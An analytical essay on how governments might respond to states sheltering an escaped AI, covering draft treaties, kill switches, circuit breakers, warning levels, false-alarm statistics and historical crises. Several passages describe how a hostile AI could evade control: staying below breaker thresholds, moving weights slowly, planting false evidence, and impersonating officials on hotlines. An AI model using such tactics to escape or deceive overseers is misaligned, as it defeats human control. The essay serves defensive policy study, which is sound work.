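The most detailed proposal of this kind comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty, with the United States and China as its central members. It sets deadlines for steps that usually drag on:

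- If one member raises a concern about another, the second must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten.
- If the treaty's Executive Council calls for an inspection, the state concerned must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Officials may watch the site in the meantime and search vehicles leaving it.

The inspection rule could save weeks of work on attribution in a harboring crisis. But the Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so a host state with one ally on the Council could keep inspectors out. A terabyte of weights could also be sent over a network long before anyone searched a truck for them.

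Under Article XII, a member may take "Protective Actions" when it has credible evidence that any state or group is developing or deploying superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. These actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and except in an emergency the member should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish what it is attacking, why, and under what conditions it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these terms. The Executive Council reviews each action and can call for sanctions on a member that misused the article.

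A member can therefore act before any vote, and the review comes afterward. This would remove the authorization stage almost entirely. The promise not to retaliate might matter even more, because fear of a wider war is one of the main reasons states hesitate. But a host that had not joined could still retaliate, as could any of its allies that had not joined.

The draft treaty is also an imperfect fit for a sheltered AI. It is meant to stop states from building superintelligence, but a sheltered AI already exists and may be far less capable. Other states might still be able to act if the host ran the AI on chips hidden from inspectors, since the treaty requires members to declare large clusters. If the AI ran openly on declared chips, Article XII might not apply. A treaty for this problem would need a trigger that explicitly covers escaped systems.

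Another idea in the draft is for American and Chinese officials to install kill switches in each other's monitored chip clusters, so that either government could permanently shut down the other's. If a host's chips had such switches, other states could stop them without the host's consent, which would shorten the later stages. But Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any.

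MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and propose starting with smaller measures that build confidence. Diplomacy in late 2026 has not gone much beyond that. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on November 30, the compact would ensure that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers report incidents quickly, and that independent experts check how developers manage the risks. It would also keep AI out of the hands of bad actors. The announcement includes no penalties and does not discuss states that shelter an AI.

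Even this modest plan faces opposition. In September, a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, adds that the timetable is very tight.

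The United States and China have taken a small step toward a channel for AI emergencies. García Herrero, a columnist for the Brussels Times, lists an "incident line" for such emergencies among the results of the September meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping (*The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit*). Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, describes it more cautiously as an agreement to discuss how to notify each other about incidents. A working line could save days at the start of a crisis, when each government might suspect the other of an attack that an AI had carried out.

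### Circuit breakers and deliberate escalation

All the arrangements described so far need a person to decide to act, whereas a circuit breaker acts automatically and people investigate afterward. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day, which happened four times in March 2020. Electrical grids disconnect equipment when the frequency of the current strays too far from normal, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down when a reading passes a safety limit.

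Gruetzemacher wants similar devices for AI. A data center could have automatic kill switches and limits on how quickly an AI may act without approval. A government could prepare to separate parts of its national network, and several governments could agree on how to shut systems down together. If a breaker fails or somebody tampers with it, it should leave the system disconnected.

Gruetzemacher recommends these breakers mainly for accidental loss of control, in which AI systems interact too quickly for people to follow. Breaking the connection ends the problem, so operators can restore it soon afterward. An AI that is working against people will adapt to the breaker, for instance by staying just below its threshold. Against such an AI, Gruetzemacher recommends a series of increasingly severe steps. Officials decide on each step, with higher levels of government deciding on the more severe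 ones, and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

| | Circuit breaker | Deliberate escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | A machine, at a preset threshold | An official with the authority to do so |
| When it ends | As soon as people have checked the system | When people have verified that the threat is gone |
| Political cost of preparing it | Low, because other industries have similar devices | High, because it needs approval at the level of national security |

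A sheltered AI would usually call for escalation, since the AI or its host would be resisting. Circuit breakers could still slow its spread. The host would be unlikely to install one to help its enemies, but cloud companies elsewhere could automatically suspend an account that began copying large models to unfamiliar machines. Network operators could also temporarily block large transfers from a suspected data center. Neither measure requires identifying the state responsible, although a host could evade both by sending the weights slowly or moving them physically.

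Shutting down power or production across a region could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so a shutdown triggered by a false reading would itself cause a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher therefore considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for the gravest steps, which should require very high confidence in the evidence and approval from the highest political level.

Gruetzemacher allows for an exception. A breaker with an extreme threshold might be useful if an AI had already damaged people's ability to organize a response. Operators might also need standing orders to shut systems down if they could no longer reach anyone in charge. Eisenhower's instructions rested on much the same reasoning. The exception would therefore apply only in a disaster far worse than an ordinary dispute with a host state.

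### Warning levels and reporting deadlines

Governments could also agree on which signs should make them start preparing. The Institute for Security and Technology proposed a system for this in February 2026, borrowing a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It tracks seven kinds of behavior: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, and gradual drift away from safe behavior. Analysts use documented cases of these to place the situation on a scale:

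| Level | What analysts have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the behaviors |
| 1 | Cases only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same behavior |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more behaviors in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and there is large-scale harm |

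A coalition could tie preparations to these levels. At Level 3, for example, it might draft sanctions and agree on who would examine the evidence, and at Level 4 it might put investigators on standby. Saving two weeks in a later crisis would justify this work even if most of the preparations proved unnecessary.

But the levels are too loosely defined to trigger penalties by themselves. The July intrusion at Hugging Face began in a company's internal test, which points to Level 1, but it reached another company's systems and did real harm, which is among the signs of Level 4. The scale also describes AI in general, so a government could agree that the world was at Level 4 without knowing whether a particular AI was running in a particular country.

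Reporting deadlines are narrower but easier to enforce. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules several governments have adopted. The European Union's code of practice gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents, and California's allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. China has added AI security incidents to its national emergency plan, which also covers earthquakes and epidemics, but Zhang and colleagues consider the country's preparations for catastrophes underdeveloped.

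Under these rules, a government could learn of an escape within days of the developer discovering it. They would not have helped with the incident that Anthropic overlooked for seven months, because Anthropic could not report what it had not noticed. They also would not require a host to report anything.

Zhang and colleagues also recommend safety policies in which developers commit in advance to particular precautions once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. A developer might promise much stronger protection for the weights of any model that can copy itself. This kind of preauthorization within a company could prevent some harboring crises by making it harder for an AI to leave.

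### What advance decisions cannot shorten

To enforce a law against sheltering an AI, governments would first have to identify the state doing it. The Europeans could start the snapback without a new investigation because international inspectors had reported on Iran's enrichment for years. No comparable inspectors visit the world's data centers. Governments could agree beforehand whose findings they would trust, and developers could keep better records of how their models behave so that investigators could recognize an escaped one. But investigators would still have to trace the AI while the host state controlled much of the evidence.

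One part of attribution is showing that the host government knows about the AI, and other states could agree in advance to do this by notifying that government. A coalition might announce that any government will have 48 hours to act after receiving the location of an escaped AI and the evidence for it. A government that had been a victim could then ask for help, while one that did nothing could no longer claim it didn't know.

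Forces also take time to move, even when the law allows them to act. India needed nobody's permission in May 2025 and still took two weeks to strike. Governments could station aircraft near likely hosts or break into their data centers' networks ahead of time, but they would have to guess correctly which states to prepare for. Stuxnet, the program the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy Iranian centrifuges, took years to develop.

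Even in the fast version of the example, removing the authorization stage would shorten the response only from 21 days to 19. An AI that needed a week to start a hidden copy abroad would still finish 12 days before the response was complete. Only measures that work before anyone has persuaded the host, such as circuit breakers on other countries' networks, could interfere in time.

A penalty announced years in advance might also help the host's leaders decide faster, because they would have had time to consider it and might refuse the AI on the first day. But it would give a determined government time to stockpile accelerators, move its money and find other trading partners. Iran had known about the snapback for ten years when the Europeans triggered it, and still let the 30 days run out.

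## False alarms, wrong targets and escalation

Governments that decide in advance how to respond have less time to discover a mistake. The accused state might not be sheltering an AI, or investigators might have misread an ordinary program. Slow diplomacy gives the accused government a chance to produce evidence and its accusers a chance to examine it. The delay can let an AI entrench itself, but it can also prevent an attack on an innocent country.

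Delay helps only if somebody uses the time to check the accusation. For most of Libya's years under sanctions, the two sides argued about where to hold the trial, which did nothing to establish whether the suspects were guilty. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how often alarms are false and how much harm waiting could do.

### How often an alarm would be true

Suppose governments collect 100,000 possible signs that a state is sheltering an AI, such as an unexplained data transfer or a building that uses too much power, and 1 in 1,000 points to a real case. Their test catches 95 percent of the real cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others.

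| | Real cases | False suspicions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged by the test | 95 | 999 |

The test correctly judges 99 percent of all suspicions, but only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, about 9 percent, are real. False alarms outnumber real ones because there are so many more innocent cases.

How often an alarm is right depends heavily on how many of the suspicions are true to begin with. If 1 in 10 were true, the same test would be right in 91 percent of its alarms. An agency that tested only suspicions backed by a defector's report might have a share of true suspicions close to that. A system that automatically scanned the world's data centers would have a much lower share, so its alarms would be wrong more often. That is a reason not to attach severe penalties to automatic triggers. Nobody knows the real share for sheltered AI, because there are no public cases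 to count.

### When to act without further checks

A government with an alarm can strike at once or wait for confirmation. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is true and *C* the cost of a mistaken strike. Let *B* be the loss that immediate action prevents compared with waiting to confirm. If the alarm is true, striking now gains *B*. If it is false, striking now costs *C*, which a check would have avoided. Immediate action is better on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or

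*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If *B* is nine times *C*, the alarm must have more than a 10 percent chance of being true. The alarm in the example has an 8.7 percent chance, which is just short. If *B* equals *C*, the chance must be more than 50 percent, and the alarm falls far short.

*B* includes only the harm that a strike today would prevent and a strike after the check would not. It is easy to set *B* too high by counting all the harm the AI might do. Suppose the AI could cause a disaster 100 times as harmful as a mistaken strike. If waiting two days for confirmation makes that disaster 1 percentage point more likely, *B* equals *C*. *B* reaches nine times *C* only if the wait adds 9 percentage points.

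*B* can also shrink during the crisis. If an AI needs a week to start a hidden copy abroad, a government that first hears of the AI on day 12 gains little by skipping a two-day check, because the copy will already exist. If the host would have switched the AI off when asked, *B* may be negative, in which case waiting would be better even if the alarm were certainly true.

People who think a rogue AI could end civilization may object that *B* is so large that almost any suspicion justifies a strike. If *B* is more than 999 times *C*, the threshold does fall below 1 in 1,000, and the formula justifies attacking on every suspicion in the example without testing any of them. A government that did this would attack 999 innocent targets for each real one. Long before it had attacked that many, its victims would have started to fight back, and the next mistake would do more harm than the first.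 The formula covers one decision at a time, so a government setting a standing policy also has to count the wars that its mistakes would cause.

### When the culprit is unknown

The formula allows only for a true alarm or a false one. In a real crisis there may be several suspects, and the best response to one may be the worst for another. This was the main difficulty in the "Robot Insurgency" exercises, which Smith and colleagues ran at RAND over two months from the spring of 2025.

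Each of the four runs had 11 to 14 players, who needed no preparation. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and the others were analysts. The third run included one official, while the fourth consisted entirely of officials. The players acted as the president's advisers. In the first of two turns, they had to respond to the cyberattack on Los Angeles without knowing who was behind it.

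| Suspected attacker | Response that players favored | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and preempt Chinese moves around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks before the AI spreads | Essential partner |

If the United States sent its fleet toward Taiwan in response to an attack by a rogue AI, it would alienate the partner it most needed. The players told the researchers that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them toward more aggressive measures.

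The players also looked for measures that would be right whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening cyberdefenses for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. A country can do all of this at home, but isolating another state's data center would be a hostile act if that state turned out to be innocent, so these measures would mainly help a coalition protect itself while it investigated. The players were unsure how much economic damage their emergency measures would do.

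These were two-hour conversations in which no player faced consequences for a wrong decision, but the conflict between the responses does not depend on how well they played.

### Two false warnings and a doubtful target

Nuclear forces have long experience with false alarms. On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American air defense command in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes, officers established that the alarm was false by checking the satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles. Data from a training exercise had got into the live system.

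On September 26, 1983, less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Sunlight reflected by clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, but his report kept the country's leaders from being told that the attack was real.

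A real missile would have arrived in about half an hour, so these officers had only minutes, but they still had time to check. A coalition facing a sheltered AI would usually have hours or days. But radar, the officers' best tool, can show whether a missile is in the air, and no comparable sensor can show from outside whether an AI in a data center is acting on its own.

Even a strike may not settle whether the target was the right one. On August 20, 1998, American missiles destroyed the al-Shifa factory in Khartoum, Sudan, in response to the embassy bombings. The United States said a soil sample taken near the factory contained a chemical used to make nerve gas. The factory had produced a large share of Sudan's medicines, and no independent evidence has since confirmed that it made weapons. A coalition that bombed a data center might likewise destroy the records that could have shown whether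 it had chosen the right target.

### The 48-hour ultimatum of 1914

The best-known case of a short deadline going wrong began with a harboring dispute. On June 28, 1914, a Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary suspected neighboring Serbia and sent an official to investigate. He reported on July 13 that he had evidence against individual Serbian officers but no proof that the Serbian government was involved. The head of Serbian military intelligence had in fact helped organize the plot. A host government today might be similarly divided, with one office protecting an AI that the cabinet knew little about.

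On July 23, 1914, Austria-Hungary sent Serbia ten demands and gave it 48 hours to accept them all. Russia asked for more time, and Austria-Hungary refused. Serbia accepted most of the demands but would not let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in a judicial inquiry on its soil. The Austro-Hungarian envoy broke off relations at once and left Belgrade the same evening. Austria-Hungary declared war on July 28. That morning the emperor of Germany, Austria-Hungary's main ally, had read the Serbian reply and concluded that there was no longer any reason for war. Within a week, most of Europe's great powers were fighting.

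A longer deadline might have given the other powers time to arrange a compromise, but the main problem was that Austria-Hungary's leaders wanted a war and had written demands they expected Serbia to reject. Advocates of speed can also use the case, because Austria-Hungary sent the demands 25 days after the murder. Germany had urged it to act quickly while Europe was still shocked, and some historians think that a rapid, limited attack might have stayed local.

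### Urgency and pauses

An ultimatum depends on urgency, because a government that thinks it has plenty of time will wait to see whether the threat is real. But the 1971 edition of George and Simons lists seven requirements for managing a crisis safely, and several of them work against that urgency. Leaders should keep personal control of each military step and avoid anything that forces the opponent to escalate. They should also build in pauses to give the opponent time to take in what has happened, read the messages it has received and decide whether to stop. George saw this conflict in all three crises the book examined.

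President Kennedy faced the problem in October 1962, after American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He imposed a naval blockade of the island in small, successive steps. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, used the time to rush to finish installing the missiles already in Cuba. Kennedy eventually sent what amounted to an ultimatum, but he had diplomats deliver it orally and offered concessions with it. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, though George warns that the crisis could easily have ended differently.

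A host could use a pause to send the weights abroad, which takes far less time than finishing a missile site. This is a reason to act quickly, but it applies most in the first hours, when there is the least evidence. George suggests easing this conflict by creating urgency through political and diplomatic means, which provoke an opponent less than troop movements do. For example, a coalition could announce the date on which it would freeze the host's money.

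The other side may also fail to recognize a pause. In early November 1950, Chinese troops in the Korean War fought sharp battles with American and South Korean forces, then broke off contact. George thinks China may have been giving Washington time to reconsider, though it may only have been following its usual guerrilla tactics. American leaders took the lull as a sign that China had limited aims or second thoughts. General Douglas MacArthur resumed his advance toward the Chinese border, and China launched an all-out offensive. A host that disconnected its AI while considering a demand might likewise get no credit if other states could not see the disconnection.

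The 1994 edition of George and Simons identifies four risks of an ultimatum. The opponent may think it is a bluff, find it too humiliating to accept, start a war rather than give in, or accept only part of it, as Serbia did. A host could do the same by shutting down the copies in its main data center and keeping the rest. The coalition would then have to decide whether the remaining copies were worth a war.

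In July 1941, President Roosevelt meant to restrict Japan's supply of American oil, but Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, refused to grant the necessary licenses, which turned the restriction into a complete embargo. Roosevelt let the embargo stand. Japan's leaders decided that they had to win an acceptable deal quickly or fight before their oil ran out, and they attacked Pearl Harbor in December. George and Simons blame the failure mainly on the size of the American demand that Japan give up its conquests in China. But the episode also shows a risk of delegation, because an official several levels below the president made the threat much harsher than Roosevelt intended.

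### Faked triggers

Once governments announce what will trigger a penalty, somebody may try to trigger it on purpose. A state could plant evidence that its rival was sheltering an AI so that a coalition would fight the rival for it. An AI might also plant evidence to distract investigators, for instance by running a weaker model in an innocent country for them to find.

States have already forged this kind of evidence. In February 2018, a program disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Parts of it closely resembled the work of a North Korean hacking group. Within weeks, researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that somebody had forged one of the strongest clues. In 2020, the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A preauthorized response begun within 48 hours might have punished the wrong country.

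The forgery failed because specialists had time to check details the forgers got wrong. An AI might make fewer mistakes, or create so many false leads that nobody could check them all. In July 2026, two cooperating companies needed days to connect an intrusion with the agents behind it, even though nobody was forging evidence.

An innocent government can counter forged evidence by letting inspectors into the building, which a guilty one would be reluctant to do. But this works only if the response leaves time for a visit, and some innocent governments would refuse out of pride or to protect military secrets.

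### When the accused state has nuclear weapons

*C* is enormous when the host state has nuclear weapons. If a mistaken strike would do 99 times as much harm as immediate action could prevent, the chance that the alarm is true must be above 99 percent to justify striking. Intelligence agencies can rarely support such a number, even when they feel sure. In October 2002, American agencies reported with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion.

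The host might also misread the purpose of an attack. A cyberattack that cut the power to a data center could disable military communications or warning radars on the same grid, and the host's commanders might think an attempt to destroy their nuclear weapons had begun. Other states might not know what orders those commanders had. George and Simons report that in 1962 Khrushchev had given Soviet commanders in Cuba advance permission to use short-range nuclear weapons against an American invasion. Historians have disputed whether that permission still stood during the missile crisis, but American officials who favored an invasion did not know about it.

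India's strikes on Pakistan suggest that limited attacks on a nuclear-armed state need not lead to nuclear war. A host may take more risks if it already regards the AI as its own. People take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain, a psychological finding that Levy (2008) applies to coercive bargaining in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*. A government that has used an AI for a year may therefore risk more to keep it than it would have risked to get it. This is a reason to make demands early, though not necessarily to strike early.

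### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to attack one another's AI projects without any agreement that permits it. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. In their view, a state that races to build superintelligence endangers its rivals because it could dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and nobody is safe if it doesn't. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage the project before it is complete, and they argue that a state that expects sabotage has less reason to race.

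Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions. It starts with spying and moves on to covert sabotage, such as making chips fail more often or spoiling a training run. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centers and power plants, then physical attacks, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. To prevent mistakes, they want governments to explain the ladder to one another in advance, build large data centers far from cities, and allow inspections that can distinguish a dangerous project from a site that serves ordinary customers. An AI inspector might one day report whether a site had complied without revealing its secrets.

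*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) summarizes and answers several critics. Iskander Rehman and colleagues warned that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. They also doubted that the threat of attack would deter anybody, since a state loses about as much by halting its own program as by having a rival wreck it. Jason Ross Arnold pointed out that states cannot easily observe each other's progress and that a sudden advance could surprise them. David Abecassis argued that the decisive stage, in which AI systems do AI research without people, might last only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond.

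Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger of mistaken attacks comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, and that inspections and an agreed escalation ladder would reduce it. They expect the decisive stage to last months or years, as most projections do. They also think deterrence can work without exact red lines, noting that nobody has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though the United States has never said precisely which attack would bring which response.

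Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the race creates much of the danger. But the inspections that would prevent mistakes under MAIM do not yet exist, and until they do, states would be acting on whatever their spies could find. Two of the arguments for MAIM are also hard to reconcile. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it, and also that states can use early sabotage to tell a rival it has crossed a line. A government whose chips keep failing may not know that anybody is sending it a message. It might blame bad luck, or it might mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage and retaliate against a state that did nothing.

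MAIM fits a sheltered AI only partly. The fear of an uncontrolled system still applies, and spies and hackers could start work without waiting for a coalition. But much of the quiet sabotage on MAIM's escalation ladder is meant to spoil training, and a sheltered AI has already been trained. Other states would have to interfere with running copies, and the host would notice that sooner.

### Safeguards on triggers

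Governments could begin with steps they can reverse, which would keep some of the speed of preauthorization and reduce the danger of acting on a mistake. A temporary measure has a small *C*, so a weaker alarm can justify it. If blocking large data transfers from a suspected site for a day does one-twentieth as much harm as it might prevent, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5 percent. The 9 percent alarm from the example would therefore justify the block, but not bombing.

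Reversible steps can still be dangerous if the other side mistakes them for preparations for war. Russia ordered general mobilization on July 30, 1914, and could in principle have sent its soldiers home. Germany gave it 12 hours to stop and then declared war on August 1. A temporary block on data transfers is less frightening than an army on the border, and governments could make it even less frightening by announcing when it will end.

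Another safeguard is to require two independent confirmations before using force. If the 1,094 alarms in the example go through a second test that is just as accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, about 90 real cases and 10 false ones remain. An alarm that passes both tests is true 90 percent of the time. The second test adds delay and misses about five more of every 100 real cases.

The calculation fails if the same error can affect both tests. Suppose a forger adds 100 fake cases that look exactly like real ones. About 90 of these would pass both tests, and fewer than half of the confirmed alarms would then be true. Agencies can also count one source twice without knowing it. The American claim before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on a single informant, who had made the story up. A coalition would do better to combine different kinds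 of evidence, such as a developer's records and a witness inside the host's data center, than to ask two governments to read the same intercepted messages.

Authority to act could also expire. A coalition might let a commander disable a data center's power supply during the 72 hours after a confirmed alarm, and require a new vote after that. This would keep an old permission from being used against a new enemy, as the American law of 2001 was. But governments can evade time limits. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must generally end military operations within 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011, the Obama administration continued its air operations over Libya past that limit, arguing that they were too limited to count as "hostilities" under the law.

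An expiry date can also encourage people to act before they lose the right to, which may be why the Europeans restored the UN sanctions on Iran when they did. For a military strike, this pressure could make an expiry date worse than open-ended permission. Making renewal easy would help, since an official who can get another 72 hours with one phone call has less reason to strike just before the first 72 run out.

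Finally, the accused government needs a quick way to answer. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct line the following year. Players in all four RAND exercises wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI, set up before a crisis so that both sides would already understand the danger. A host could use such a line to ask for help, offer an inspection, or explain that its data center had lost contact because of a power failure.

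A hotline only helps if the other side answers, and China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. An AI could also interfere with the hotline or imitate the people on it. Players in one of the RAND exercises expected a widespread rogue AI to have compromised most ordinary communications, and wanted a separate system they could trust. Officials could exchange codes in person beforehand so each side could tell whether it was talking to the other government or to the AI.
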